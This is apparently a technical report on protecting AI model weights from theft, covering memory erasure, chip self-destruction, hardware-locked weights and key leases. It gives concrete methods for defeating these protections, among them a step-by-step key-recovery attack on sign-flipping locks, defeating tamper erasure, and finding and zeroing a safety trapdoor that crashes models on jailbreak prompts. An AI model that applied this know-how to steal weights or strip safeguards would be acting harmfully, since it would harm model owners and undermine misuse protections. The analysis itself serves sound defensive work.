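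*CODIC* proposes a defence for memory that has already lost power. Its modified DRAM deletes all its contents whenever it powers up, before anyone can read them. The data may survive in the cells while the chip is off, but it disappears as soon as a thief powers up the chip in another machine. This needs no battery or sensor, and cooling the chip doesn't help the attacker. But manufacturers would have to change the memory chips, and the defence wouldn't stop someone who kept the memory powered throughout the theft.

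## Destroying the chip or drive physically

If a drive holds only ciphertext and every known copy of the key has been erased, burning the drive adds little protection. It would keep the ciphertext from a thief who later finds a forgotten copy of the key, but the thief may be able to get the same ciphertext from a backup. Destroying the hardware is more useful if the key erasure might fail, or if the owner also wants to stop the thief from using the processor.

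### When erasing isn't enough

An attacker may be able to block the erasure. Memory cells can hold their contents at a lower voltage than the surrounding logic needs to work, so lowering the supply voltage to the right level may disable the erasing circuit while keeping the key intact. An attacker with a focused ion beam could also cut the connection between the sensor and the erasing circuit, which would block physical destruction too if the destructive device relies on the same connection. Destruction therefore helps against a blocked erasure only if it has its own trigger and energy supply. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading several sensors through the enclosure, each able to trigger the response independently.

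Erasure can also leave traces. A flash cell stores data as an amount of charge, and *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage* (Hasan and Ray, 2020) showed that some of the old data can remain readable after a digital erasure. SRAM that held the same key for years can keep a faint imprint of it. A thief may be able to rebuild a key from such traces, though faint traces of a few thousand weights would be worthless.

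The best reason to break a processor is to prevent its later use. Deleting the chip's start-up key is a less destructive way to do this, and so is deleting the calibration constants that its connections to other chips depend on, which O'Gara and colleagues also suggest. But unlike physical damage, relying on a deleted key has a weakness, which Petrie and Aarne point out. If the key protected firmware that every chip of that model uses, an attacker could revive all the chips with one leaked copy of the firmware, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

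An AI company that only wants to keep its weights secret has less need to disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne say it should delete the keys and data and make sure that nobody keeps using an accelerator that an attacker has tampered with. Each accelerator could send a frequent "all OK" signal, and staff would investigate any that stopped sending it.

### Overvoltage and antifuses

The transistors in a modern processor run at about one volt, and several volts can permanently damage them. One option Petrie and Aarne describe is to charge large capacitors during normal operation and discharge them into critical parts of the chip when the sensors detect tampering. This needs only simple extra circuits and doesn't change the main chip, so a company could add it to accelerators it already owns.

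The surge has to reach the processor, though. If it burned out only a voltage regulator on the circuit board, a thief could replace the regulator. An attacker could also prevent the surge by draining the capacitors first.

A voltage source is harder for an attacker to reach if it is built into the chip. Tada, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) designed a circuit for a cryptographic processor with an attack sensor on the same chip. When the sensor detects an attack, an inductor and a single transistor produce an impulse of more than 10 volts, which destroys the processor. An inductor stores energy only while current flows through it, so the circuit presumably doesn't work once the attacker has cut the power.

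A University of Vermont team presented two built-in "circuit suicide" methods at a chip design conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*. One raises the operating voltage to 2.5 volts, which makes the chip break down faster until short circuits form, as PCIM News' *Self-destructing circuits could help defend against attacks* explains. The team, which worked with the chip company Marvell, also wants to prevent counterfeiting, since a company could make its discarded chips useless to resellers.

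Antifuses damage a chip more selectively. An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that a high voltage turns into a permanent connection. Petrie and Aarne propose scattering thousands or millions of them through an accelerator and designing the chip to work only while they are in the right pattern. A tamper response would then trigger them throughout the chip, creating too many faults to repair.

The manufacturer has to design antifuses into the chip, so nobody can retrofit them. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that making such changes to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total before chips without the changes were no longer useful for that purpose. Capacitors are therefore the more realistic choice for accelerators already in service.

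Neither method erases the weights in an accelerator's HBM. Breaking the processor stops it from refreshing that memory, so a thief would have to find another way to read the chips before the data faded. But the processor also overwrites the memory, so a surge that comes too early interrupts the erasure it was meant to back up. A designer should therefore destroy the processor last, with a timer that triggers its destruction anyway if the overwriting stalls.

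### Burning, swelling and shattering

Researchers have proposed destroying chips with a thin film of nanothermite, a material made of very small particles that react with each other and release intense heat. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* describes an add-on module that used such a film to irreversibly destroy a silicon chip in less than 10 milliseconds. That is faster than overwriting an accelerator's memory, which takes at least 24 milliseconds, but slower than the key erasure in IBM's coprocessor.

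The energy is already in the film, so an attacker can't drain it as they could drain a capacitor. But Petrie and Aarne consider the approach experimental. A current accelerator chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so anything between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. The film would also have to stay stable on a hot chip for years.

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia used a polymer that swells. Above 80 °C it expands to about seven times its original volume and breaks the thin silicon chip attached to it in less than ten seconds, according to De Vincenti, writing for the university. The team also connected it to location, light and pressure sensors. EEDesignIt's *Mission Impossible Self-Destructing Gadgets Not So Impossible* gives a slightly longer time of 10 to 15 seconds, with a heater drawing 500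 to 600 milliwatts. The energy needed is therefore somewhere between

0.5 watts × 10 seconds = 5 joules and 0.6 watts × 15 seconds = 9 joules,

which is less than the 24 joules needed to overwrite one accelerator's memory.

However, the polymer is poorly suited to accelerators. It broke silicon up to 90 micrometres thick, whereas a large processor chip is often more than 700 micrometres thick. An accelerator can also approach 80 °C in normal use. A different polymer could raise the activation temperature to as much as 250 °C, but the ten-second delay would remain, which is long enough for an intruder with a working connection to copy everything in an accelerator's memory.

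Much of the work on shattering electronics began with the US military's research agency, DARPA. *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013) describes the agency's Vanishing Programmable Resources programme, announced that January. Cheap radios, phones and remote sensors had become so common on battlefields that soldiers couldn't recover them all, and an enemy could reuse or study those left behind. DARPA wanted electronics that performed about as well as commercial products but would physically disappear on command. The aim was to deny an enemy the hardware itself, which erasing a key can't do.

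Two of the programme's projects used glass. IBM received $3.45 million to develop a glass base that would shatter when triggered by a radio signal, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Chip Will Self Destruct (If DARPA Can Get It To)*. In September 2015, PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, demonstrated a chip built on Gorilla Glass, the toughened glass used in smartphone screens. The Register (2015) reported that DARPA had put $2 million into that research and that the chip might be used to store encryption keys.

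PARC's researchers chemically treated the glass to build up stress. Chua, Limb and colleagues (2017), in *Transient electronics based on frangible stress-engineered glass substrates*, describe the glass as strong and stable until it is damaged, when it rapidly breaks into small fragments. Hackett (2015), in *Xerox Has Made Disintegrating Computer Chips*, reports that heat, sound, a laser or a radio wave could trigger the break, and that the leftover energy keeps cracking the shards into smaller pieces. An intruder who drilled into the glass might well shatter it even without a sensor to detect the drill.

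This design might work for a small chip that holds a wrapping key, but probably not for an accelerator, because glass conducts heat far worse than silicon and the manufacturer would have to rebuild the chip on a different base.

Another group enclosed its electronics in a plastic shell that vaporises after a radio signal. Lal, one of the researchers, says in Popular Science's *These self-destructing electronics can turn your data to dust on command* that the stress can also break the chip inside into tiny pieces. Lal expects the device to be safe to handle most of the time but advises against holding it while it destroys itself.

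### Drives with a destruct button

Some solid-state drives come with a self-destruct function. In 2025 the Taiwanese company Team Group announced the P250Q-M80, a drive with up to 2 TB of capacity, enough for the whole one-trillion-weight model. It has a red button that offers two quite different functions:

- **Erase.** Holding the button for five to ten seconds makes the drive delete its data. The owner can use the drive again afterwards.
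- **Destroy.** Holding it for longer than ten seconds sends a high voltage through the flash chips. The company's video shows smoke coming out of the drive.

An earlier product, RunCore's InVincible, offered a similar choice, according to an announcement published by TechPowerUp. One mode overwrote the whole drive with meaningless data, and the other sent an excessive current through the flash.

The erase function's effectiveness depends on its method. Overwriting all 2 TB would take about six minutes at the Team Group drive's maximum write speed of 5.5 GB/s, as reported by the hardware news site CNX Software (2025), whereas replacing an encryption key is almost instant. Tom's Hardware's *This new SSD will literally self destruct* couldn't establish which method the drive uses and assumed that some data might be recoverable afterwards.

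Team Group says that if the power fails, the drive resumes erasing when next switched on. That stops a thief who plugs the drive into a computer, but not one who removes the flash chips and reads them directly, as Wei, Grupp and colleagues did in their erasure tests. The drive has no battery, according to the product award scheme Taiwan Excellence, so it presumably can't start either function after a thief pulls it out of the server.

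Team Group says the destroy function makes the data irrecoverable, a claim that Tom's Hardware reported without testing. Smoke from the drive shows that something burned, but the surge might destroy the circuits around the memory cells and leave charge in many of the cells. Reading those cells would take a specialist laboratory and might be impossible, but an owner worried about state attackers would want to see the results of an attempt.

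The button also requires someone to stand next to the drive for more than ten seconds during a break-in. Team Group mentions an "event-based trigger" as an alternative, which might let a tamper sensor start the destruction.

### How small the pieces have to be

Swanson (2011), in *Destroying Flash Memory-Based Storage Devices*, worked out how finely a shredder has to cut flash memory to make it unreadable. The required size, measured along each piece's longest dimension, depends on the attacker.

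Someone with a good electronics laboratory can unsolder an undamaged flash chip and read it. The smallest flash package (the casing around the chip) was 10 mm on a side, so Swanson recommended pieces of at most 7.5 mm to ensure that no package stayed whole. A more skilled attacker could remove the silicon from a broken package and connect it to new wires, so the silicon itself has to break. The silicon chips measured 10 to 15 mm along their shorter side, and Swanson halved this to get pieces of 5 to 7.5 mm, concluding that 5 mm was enough against all but the best-funded and most determined attackers.

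For an attacker with almost unlimited money and time, Swanson assumed that even a fragment of silicon might be readable, and required that no page (the smallest unit that a drive writes) stay in one piece. In the flat flash chips of the time, two pages shared each row of cells, so every bit of a page took up a width of four times the chip's smallest feature. For an 8-kilobyte page (65,536 bits) on a chip with 20-nanometre features, that gives

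page width = 65,536 × 4 × 20 nanometres ≈ 5.2 mm.

Swanson halved this to get a maximum piece size of 2.6 mm. The limit ranged from about 0.5 to 2.5 mm for drives then on sale, and Swanson expected that future drives might need pieces as small as 0.2 mm. Swanson thought it unlikely that anyone could develop a way to recover data from pieces of these sizes.

The same geometry shows why shredding can't replace key erasure. A 32-byte key has 256 bits, so it takes up only

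256 × 4 × 20 nanometres ≈ 0.02 mm

of a row. An unencrypted key could easily survive whole on a piece that meets even the 0.2 mm limit.

Since 2011, flash manufacturers have started stacking memory cells in hundreds of layers, and they can now fit roughly 15 gigabits into a square millimetre of chip. A fragment 2 mm square could therefore contain about 7 GB of data. Extracting the data would be extremely difficult because the fragment would have lost most of the circuits that select and read the cells, but Swanson's formula doesn't cover this kind of chip.

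Official guidance has also moved away from a single particle size. The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) required staff to reduce solid-state devices to pieces of nominally 2 mm. The current version, the *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), gives no size for flash and requires either a machine from the agency's approved list or burning at more than 500 °C. For DRAM and SRAM, it also accepts an hour without power. According to Blancco, NIST's 2025 guidelines warn that shredding and pulverising become less effective as storage gets denser.

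All this guidance is for routine disposal, when staff can feed drives into a machine one at a time. NSA covers emergency destruction in a separate document from 2008. A self-destructing drive or chip has to destroy its data where it is installed, and its owner can't assume that scorched or cracked flash is as unreadable as flash destroyed by an approved machine.

### Blowing up a GPU

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, presented the most drastic tests on AI hardware. The speaker argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroization, and that ordinary industrial explosives would be cheaper and simpler than specially engineered films. A licensed company carried out the explosive work with federal, state and local permits.

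The talk lists eight tests on Nvidia's P100, an AI accelerator introduced in 2016:

| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| Chip pulverised, shattered or otherwise destroyed | 4 |
| Chip knocked loose | 1 |
| Chip intact, or no clear effect | 3 |

These results don't support the speaker's claim that the method is reliable. Two of the four successes used explosives other than the type the speaker recommends. The recommended type destroyed the chip in two of six tests.

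The speaker changed the arrangement from test to test while looking for one that worked, so the failures don't count directly against the final version. But that version appears only once in the list, and a tester would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a method works at least 99% of the time. The speaker also cites the explosives' long record in the oil industry, which is good evidence that they go off when they should, but not that they destroy a GPU.

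The P100 does not represent current hardware well. Nvidia's B200 package has two large processor chips and eight stacks of memory, while the P100's has one processor chip and four stacks. A blast that pulverises one chip might leave part of a larger package intact.

The listed results also don't include any attempt to recover data. A shattered chip is convincing enough evidence that the processor can't be used again. But secrecy depends on what happens to the memory beside it, and the results mostly describe the processor. A memory chip that the blast only knocked loose might still hold readable secrets, although anything in ordinary working memory would soon fade.

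### Fire, shipping and permits

The methods differ in what they do to the chip and in how much danger they pose to people. The entries on danger in this comparison are judgements, not test results.

| Method | What it damages | Source of energy | Speed | Can owners retrofit it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitor overvoltage | Transistors | Charged capacitors | Probably milliseconds | Yes | Shock, smoke |
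| Antifuses | The chip's internal settings | Small high-voltage supply | Probably under a second | No | Very little |
| Reactive film | Silicon and wiring | Chemicals in the film | Under 10 milliseconds | Possibly, as an add-on | Burns, fire |
| Swelling polymer | Thin silicon | 5 to 9 joules of electricity | About 10 seconds | Only with very thin chips | Minor burns |
| Stressed glass | The chip's base | Stress in the glass | Very fast | No | Flying splinters |
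| Explosives | The whole chip | Explosive | Almost instant | Yes, with modified parts | Serious injury |

Smoke from one burning drive could set off a data centre's fire alarm, and if the building uses sprinklers, the water might do more damage than the intruder. Many accelerators destroying themselves at once could start a larger fire. Technicians, who regularly replace failed hardware, would also have to handle devices that could burn or explode. A false trigger that sets off an explosive could seriously injure someone, whereas one that erases a key would only lose the owner data or a device.

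The BSides speaker acknowledges much of this. An organisation using explosives would need permits to store and handle them, trained staff, safe procedures for installation and maintenance, and a way to dispose of retired protected hardware. It would also have to test the finished assemblies against shipping regulations and get them correctly classified for transport. The rules vary between countries, which makes it harder for a company to move accelerators between its sites.

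In the long term, the speaker proposes a sealed unit that contains the blast, is certified as a whole, and can be shipped and installed without a licence. The talk lists building and certifying this containment as future work, yet also describes the approach as suitable for immediate deployment. Without the containment, it might be suitable for a test range, but hardly for a data centre where people work.

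## Weights that give wrong results outside their own hardware

Because an accelerator has to compute on unencrypted weights, some researchers alter the model so that it works correctly only on hardware that holds a secret key. Someone who copies the weights to another machine can still run them, but gets bad answers. The memory never contains a version that a thief could use directly, and after a breach the device has to erase only the key.

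### Flipping the signs of neurons

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed an early scheme of this kind, the hardware-protected neural network (HPNN). A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In the basic design, each neuron multiplies its inputs x by its weights a, adds a constant b, and passes the result on only if it is positive:

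z = a·x + b, output = max(z, 0).

HPNN gives some of the neurons a key bit K, which is 0 or 1, and the hardware computes

z = (−1)ᴷ × (a·x + b).

When K is 1, the hardware reverses the sign. If the weighted sum is −3, the neuron then outputs 3, whereas ordinary hardware would output 0. The developer trains the network with the key in place, so the finished weights suit those reversed signs. According to *Older and Wiser* (2024), the scheme puts the key on the chip and modifies the units that do the multiplying and adding. (*Older and Wiser* itself proposes locking a model to the way a particular chip's transistors have aged.)

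Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped by 73% to 80% without the key. They also found the scheme robust to fine-tuning, in which a thief trains the stolen weights further to repair them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes even more computing than training a new model.

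Li and colleagues then tested HPNN on four image classifiers and got much less encouraging results. For each classifier, they averaged the accuracy over 16 random wrong keys.

| Network | Accuracy with the right key | With wrong short keys | With wrong long keys | Time to recover the long key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (MLP) | 98.1% | 27.6% (32 bits) | 7.5% (128 bits) | 0.35 seconds |
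| LeNet | 99.0% | 86.7% (32 bits) | 16.4% (128 bits) | 10 seconds |
| ResNet | 95.2% | 95.2% (64 bits) | 94.9% (196 bits) | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 98.9% | 98.7% (64 bits) | 98.0% (196 bits) | 112 minutes |

The lock had little effect on the two larger networks. A 128-bit key controls 40% of the small network's 320 hidden neurons, but a 196-bit key controls only a tiny share of the neurons in a large network. A thief could never guess a 196-bit key, but doesn't need to if the model works almost as well without it. Locking many more neurons would probably do more damage, and may explain the larger drops in the original paper.

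The last column of the table comes from an attack that recovered every bit of the key in all twelve tests. The attacker has the locked weights and can also send inputs to a working device:

1. Using the weights, find an input for which one neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero. Reversing the sign of zero changes nothing, so the neuron's own key bit doesn't matter here.
2. Change the input very slightly, so that this neuron's sum rises or falls while the others in its layer stay the same.
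3. Watch the device's output. If it changes when the sum rises, the key bit is 0. If it changes when the sum falls, the bit is 1.
4. Repeat for the other locked neurons, then move on to the next layer.

For some neurons no such small change exists, so the attack estimates the remaining bits by training on the device's outputs and checks them before moving on. The attack needed between 156 and about 123,000 queries.

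Erasing the key in a seized device stops this attack only if the thief can't query another device with the same key. A company that sells access to its model routinely answers such queries. However, the attack relies on numerical outputs and the max(z, 0) rule. Many language models use other rules, and a service that returns only text would give an attacker much less information.

### Using the chip itself as the key

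In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid using a stored key. Their "hard" locks scramble the weights with a fingerprint the device measures from its own behaviour. One such fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. It also identifies only the chip design, so the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000, two Nvidia cards built on the same design, gave the same value. A thief could unlock the model by buying the right type of GPU.

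The random start-up state of a chip's SRAM provides a fingerprint that is unique to that device and unpredictable enough to serve as an ordinary encryption key. Using the fingerprint this way is full encryption with a key derived from the hardware, as with the enclosures whose structure provides the key.

Their "soft" locks make a model accurate only in a compressed form that the owner's chips handle efficiently. Fine-tuning minimises

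error in the authorised form + λ × (ε − error in the unauthorised form)².

The first term keeps the model accurate on authorised hardware. The second pushes its error on other hardware towards a high target, ε, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Clifford and colleagues estimate that undoing this would cost about as much as fine-tuning the model, which is small for anyone able to steal and run frontier weights. They also say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and they don't try to stop attackers who have physical access to the authorised hardware.

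### Locks for language models

*LLA* (2025) adapts the idea to generative models. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of intermediate values, h, and then combines them with a matrix W called the down-projection. *LLA* has the hardware shuffle h in an order that depends on the key. If P stands for the shuffle and Pᵀ for its reverse, then

W h = (W Pᵀ)(P h).

The owner can therefore store W with its columns in shuffled order, and the hardware shuffles the values to match. Any other machine multiplies many values by the wrong weights. The owner can lock a model after training it, which is a big advantage over HPNN because training is so expensive. The design also includes measures against fine-tuning and attackers who query a working device. But it needs extra circuits in the accelerator, so an AI company would have to persuade its chip supplier to add them.

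Other schemes work with existing GPUs by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that other software can't read. The TEE gives the GPU disguised weights, the GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE corrects the result. These schemes are designed mainly for phones and laptops, but data centres face the same problem of protecting weights on a GPU.

The correction must take little computation. Multiplying a list of 8,192 values by a square matrix takes 8,192² ≈ 67 million multiplications. Undoing a disguise made with another full matrix would take as many, so the TEE might as well do the original multiplication itself. Reordering or rescaling the list takes only about 8,192 operations. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that designers usually choose reordering, rescaling and simple masks for this reason.

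Attackers have exploited that simplicity repeatedly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a system that saves time by reusing a fixed set of random noise vectors. The attack recovers the secret reorderings one layer at a time until it has all the weights. Another scheme, ArrowCloak, adds a shared secret vector to the weights to hide their directions, which an earlier attack had used. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* breaks it by exploiting the regular pattern the added vector leaves. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) argues that no combination of the usual tricks can effectively hide the directions of a weight matrix's columns.

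KeyObf, a recent proposal from *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), needs no trusted hardware. The model gives correct results only with a user's credential, and the owner can add users without changing the model. But a thief who steals a credential along with the file can presumably run the model anywhere. Given this record, an owner should expect a disguise only to delay a thief, and should assume that a capable state could remove it.

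### Ruining a model with one number

Very little damage can ruin a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set single weights to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. They measured average accuracy on seven tests, and perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
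|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81% when it was shown the start of a sentence about winter being cold. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9%. The super weight sits in an early down-projection matrix and produces a very large value that persists through all later layers. Among other things, this value seems to keep the probability of common words like "the" low. Yu and colleagues found no more than six super weights in any model they examined.

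Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. Zeroing the published positions raised perplexity enormously in all five models, although OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 73.3%. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights they could find had no effect. Size alone doesn't identify a super weight, so an owner would have to check that altering the chosen weights damages the model. Many frontier models split each layer into "experts" and use only a few at a time. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal, so such models may have similar weak points.

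This looks like a fast way to destroy a model, because a device could overwrite six numbers almost instantly, even if it had no time to overwrite terabytes.

### Why the damage may be cheap to repair

However, the thief still has all the other weights. If the company built its model on one that anyone can download, the thief may be able to copy the missing weight from the original. Yu and colleagues have published the positions of such weights in several open models, and found the same positions in the chat versions they checked.

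Otherwise the thief has to search, but the model gives away where to look. Yu and colleagues locate a super weight by running one prompt and looking for spikes in the values that enter and leave each down-projection matrix. Zeroing the weight suppresses the outgoing spike. The incoming one should still be there, because the model computes it before it reaches the damaged weight. In Llama-7B that would leave 4,096 possible positions. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so there are at most

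4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 270 million combinations.

The thief probably doesn't need the exact value either. When Yu and colleagues made super weights somewhat larger, the models got slightly better. Trying ten values at each position would take about 41,000 short runs, which one good GPU could probably finish within an hour. If the owner replaced the weight with a zero, looking for zeros might be quicker. The search would be harder if several super weights were missing, but still far easier than guessing a 256-bit key.

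The thief could also try to repair the damaged model by fine-tuning it. Subramanian and colleagues found that training only the super weights of an intact model reduced it to random guessing, and that including their immediate neighbours didn't help. Small, coordinated changes across whole layers worked well and required training only 0.16% as many numbers as the model contains. A thief would probably try that method, but neither group tested it on a damaged model, so we can only guess how well it would repair one.

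Experience with pruning, in which developers delete weights to make a model smaller, suggests that the result would be useful but imperfect. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed 30% to 50% of a model's weights without needing to retrain it. When pruning causes damage, developers usually fine-tune the model afterwards. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that fine-tuning partly recovers the model's knowledge, but that the model may get stuck repeating the same words.

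An owner can corrupt more of the model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* lists a scheme called NNSplitter that alters about 0.002% of the weights, or 20 million in a trillion-weight model. The correct values serve as the key, so the owner has to keep all 40 megabytes of them, plus their positions, somewhere safe. A 32-byte encryption key is much easier to guard and erase.

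Full encryption also prevents a thief from repairing the model gradually. A thief with a corrupted model can make a change, see whether the answers improve, and keep going in that direction. Guessing an encryption key gives no such feedback, because a key with 255 of its 256 bits right produces the same kind of nonsense as one that is completely wrong. Corruption is therefore best used as an extra measure for weights already decrypted in memory, in case the device does not finish erasing them.

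### Decoy weights

Corruption that a thief doesn't notice might be more useful than corruption that ruins the model, since the thief would have no reason to try a repair. *Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) describes a related idea for password-based encryption, in which decrypting with any of a number of wrong keys gives a plausible but false message.

Ordinary password-based encryption is vulnerable to password guessing. Software typically turns the password into a key by applying a scrambling function many times, and Juels and Ristenpart give 10,000 repetitions as a common choice. Trying a million likely passwords then takes 10 billion applications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. If the message is English text, the attacker can recognize the right password because only that one produces English.

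Now suppose the secret is a random four-digit PIN. The owner can derive a number from the password and store

(PIN + derived number) mod 10,000,

which means keeping only the last four digits of the sum. Subtracting the number derived from a wrong password always gives another four-digit PIN. The attacker ends up with a long list of PINs and can't tell from the list which one is real.

Honey encryption is mainly for weak keys, because a random 256-bit key is already too hard to guess. Juels and Ristenpart suggest that it could still help if part of a strong key leaked. *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security* proves that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always recover a honey-encrypted message after obtaining a limited number of encryptions of known messages.

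Making wrong keys produce believable results is much harder for model weights than for PINs. Every four-digit number is a possible PIN, but almost no list of a trillion numbers is a working language model. An encoder could make wrong keys produce numbers with the right statistics, and the file might look convincing until the thief ran it and got gibberish at the first prompt. A more careful thief could ask 100 questions with four possible answers each. A model that guesses at random has less than a one in ten million chance of getting at least 50 right.

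The only convincing decoy is a real model that is weaker than the one the thief wanted. The company could label an older model as its newest and leave it in a less protected place. The thief could still detect the decoy with benchmarks if they knew what scores to expect. If the real model scores 90% on a test and the decoy 80%, 500 questions are enough to tell them apart, since the random error is about two percentage points. The thief could also send the same prompts to the stolen model and the company's public service and compare the answers. A decoy for an unreleased model would fool the thief for longer because there are no public scores or answers to compare it with.

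The company also has to accept that the decoy may be stolen. An old model may have little commercial value but still be dangerous if misused. Losing a model that anyone can download would do no harm, but the thief might recognise it by comparing its weights with the public version.

### A trap inside the model

*Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Destruct, a method that makes a model crash when someone asks it for harmful content. It does this whether or not anyone has stolen the model, so it is not the response to a breach that its name suggests.

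The trap uses a limit on the size of numbers. Language models commonly use a 16-bit format called BF16, whose largest value, Ω, is about 3.39 × 10³⁸. Part of each layer, called an attention head, multiplies two lists of values, the query and the key (which has nothing to do with cryptographic keys). If both have a size of about

√Ω ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹,

their product reaches the limit and overflows. The hardware records the result as infinity, and later steps turn it into "not a number". Depending on the software, the model then stops with an error or repeats one meaningless token.

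Katz and colleagues recorded a model's internal values for 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts. They identified directions in those values that the harmless prompts barely activated, then selected the ones that the harmful prompts activated most. They scaled these directions up by a large factor and added them to the query and key weights of a single attention head. Harmful prompts should then trigger the overflow, while the added weights should stay almost inactive on harmless ones.

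They tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using four sets of adversarial prompts and four sets of ordinary questions. These are averages over the sets for four of the models:

| Model | Successful attacks, before → after | Ordinary questions refused, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% → 8.3% | 0.5% → 3.8% | 70% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5% → 4.5% | 2.3% → 3.5% | 83% → 83% |
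| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% → 6.3% | 2.0% → 20.8% | 7% → 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% → 11.8% | 0% → 0.5% | 27% → 27% |

Katz and colleagues write that Self-Destruct allowed fewer successful attacks than four other defences on every model except Llama-3.2-1B. Their full results show another exception, Falcon3-7B, and a tie on Gemma-2-9B. This is still a strong result for a change to one attention head that adds no computation. False alarms are a problem on some models. After the change, Llama-3.2-3B refused 36 of 100 harmless questions about everyday physics. The accuracy figures are less reliable. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1% on the same questions before the change, although each has only two possible answers, so the scoring probably missed many correct ones.

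The trap worked the same way on several types of Nvidia GPU and on Apple chips. This consistency is good for a safety feature, but it means the trap doesn't tie the model to its owner's hardware. A thief could use the stolen copy for anything that doesn't set off the trap, such as studying the model or writing ordinary software.

Fine-tuning failed at the first step in every test, even on harmless data, because the method's huge weights made the calculations break down. But Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who knows about the method can find those weights and set them to zero. In models such as Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, normal weights have at most two digits, so a search for anything above 100,000 would expose the altered head. The search would take only minutes, even for a 2 TB file.

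Katz and colleagues also set the trap to crash the model when a prompt contains a chosen passcode. An owner could instead try to make the model crash unless the prompt contains the passcode, which would come closer to protecting a stolen copy. Katz and colleagues didn't test this, and a thief could remove the trap with the same search.

*Self-Destructive Language Models* describes a different defence against misuse, called SEAM, which trains a model so that its performance collapses if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. A thief who wants only the model's existing abilities can run the stolen copy without fine-tuning it.

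## Who or what gives the order to erase

A good security module erases its keys in less than a millisecond once triggered. The trigger could be a sensor inside the enclosure, a person on site, or a signed message from headquarters. A device can also erase its keys when messages from a server stop arriving.

| Trigger | What a thief must block or forge | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensor | Block the alarm signal, or feed the monitor normal-looking readings | Nothing changes |
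| Person on site | Keep staff away from the button, or persuade them that nothing is wrong | Nothing changes |
| Remote command | Block the message | The command doesn't arrive and the keys stay |
| Silence | Forge renewals, keep the real ones coming, or slow the device's clock | The keys expire and the service stops |

Only the sensor is likely to react fast enough to stop an intruder who is already probing a circuit board. But it detects only physical disturbance, so it won't help if someone threatens an administrator into unlocking the machine. A person can recognise that kind of danger, but needs minutes to act and must be free to do so.

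Headquarters can use a remote command to erase keys in a building that intruders already control, unless the intruders cut the cable first. With a silence trigger, cutting the cable starts a countdown to erasure.

### A one-hour lease

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne describe modified firmware that could stop an accelerator unless its manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorised it to continue. They aim to enforce rules on AI development, but an AI company could use the same mechanism to limit how long a seized machine can decrypt the company's weights.

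Suppose a server at another site holds the wrapping key and lends it to each machine for one hour. The machine requests a renewal every ten minutes, and each renewal restarts the hour. Every request includes a new random number, which the server signs together with the new expiry time, so an attacker can't reuse an old renewal. If no renewal arrives for an hour, the machine erases the wrapping key, the data keys and the decrypted weights.

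If intruders cut the network at noon, the last renewal arrived between 11:50 and 12:00, so the keys expire between 12:50 and 13:00. The same happens if a builder cuts the cable by accident. The service survives any outage shorter than 50 minutes and stops in any outage longer than an hour. A shorter lease reduces the exposure and the tolerance for outages by the same amount:

| Lease | Renewal | Weights stay readable after a cut | Longest outage the service is sure to survive |
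|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Every minute | 4–5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 50–60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 24 hours | Every hour | 23–24 hours | 23 hours |

Even a five-minute lease is far too long to stop an intruder who can copy an accelerator's memory in seconds. A lease is more useful against someone who takes the machine to a laboratory and needs days to get through the enclosure.

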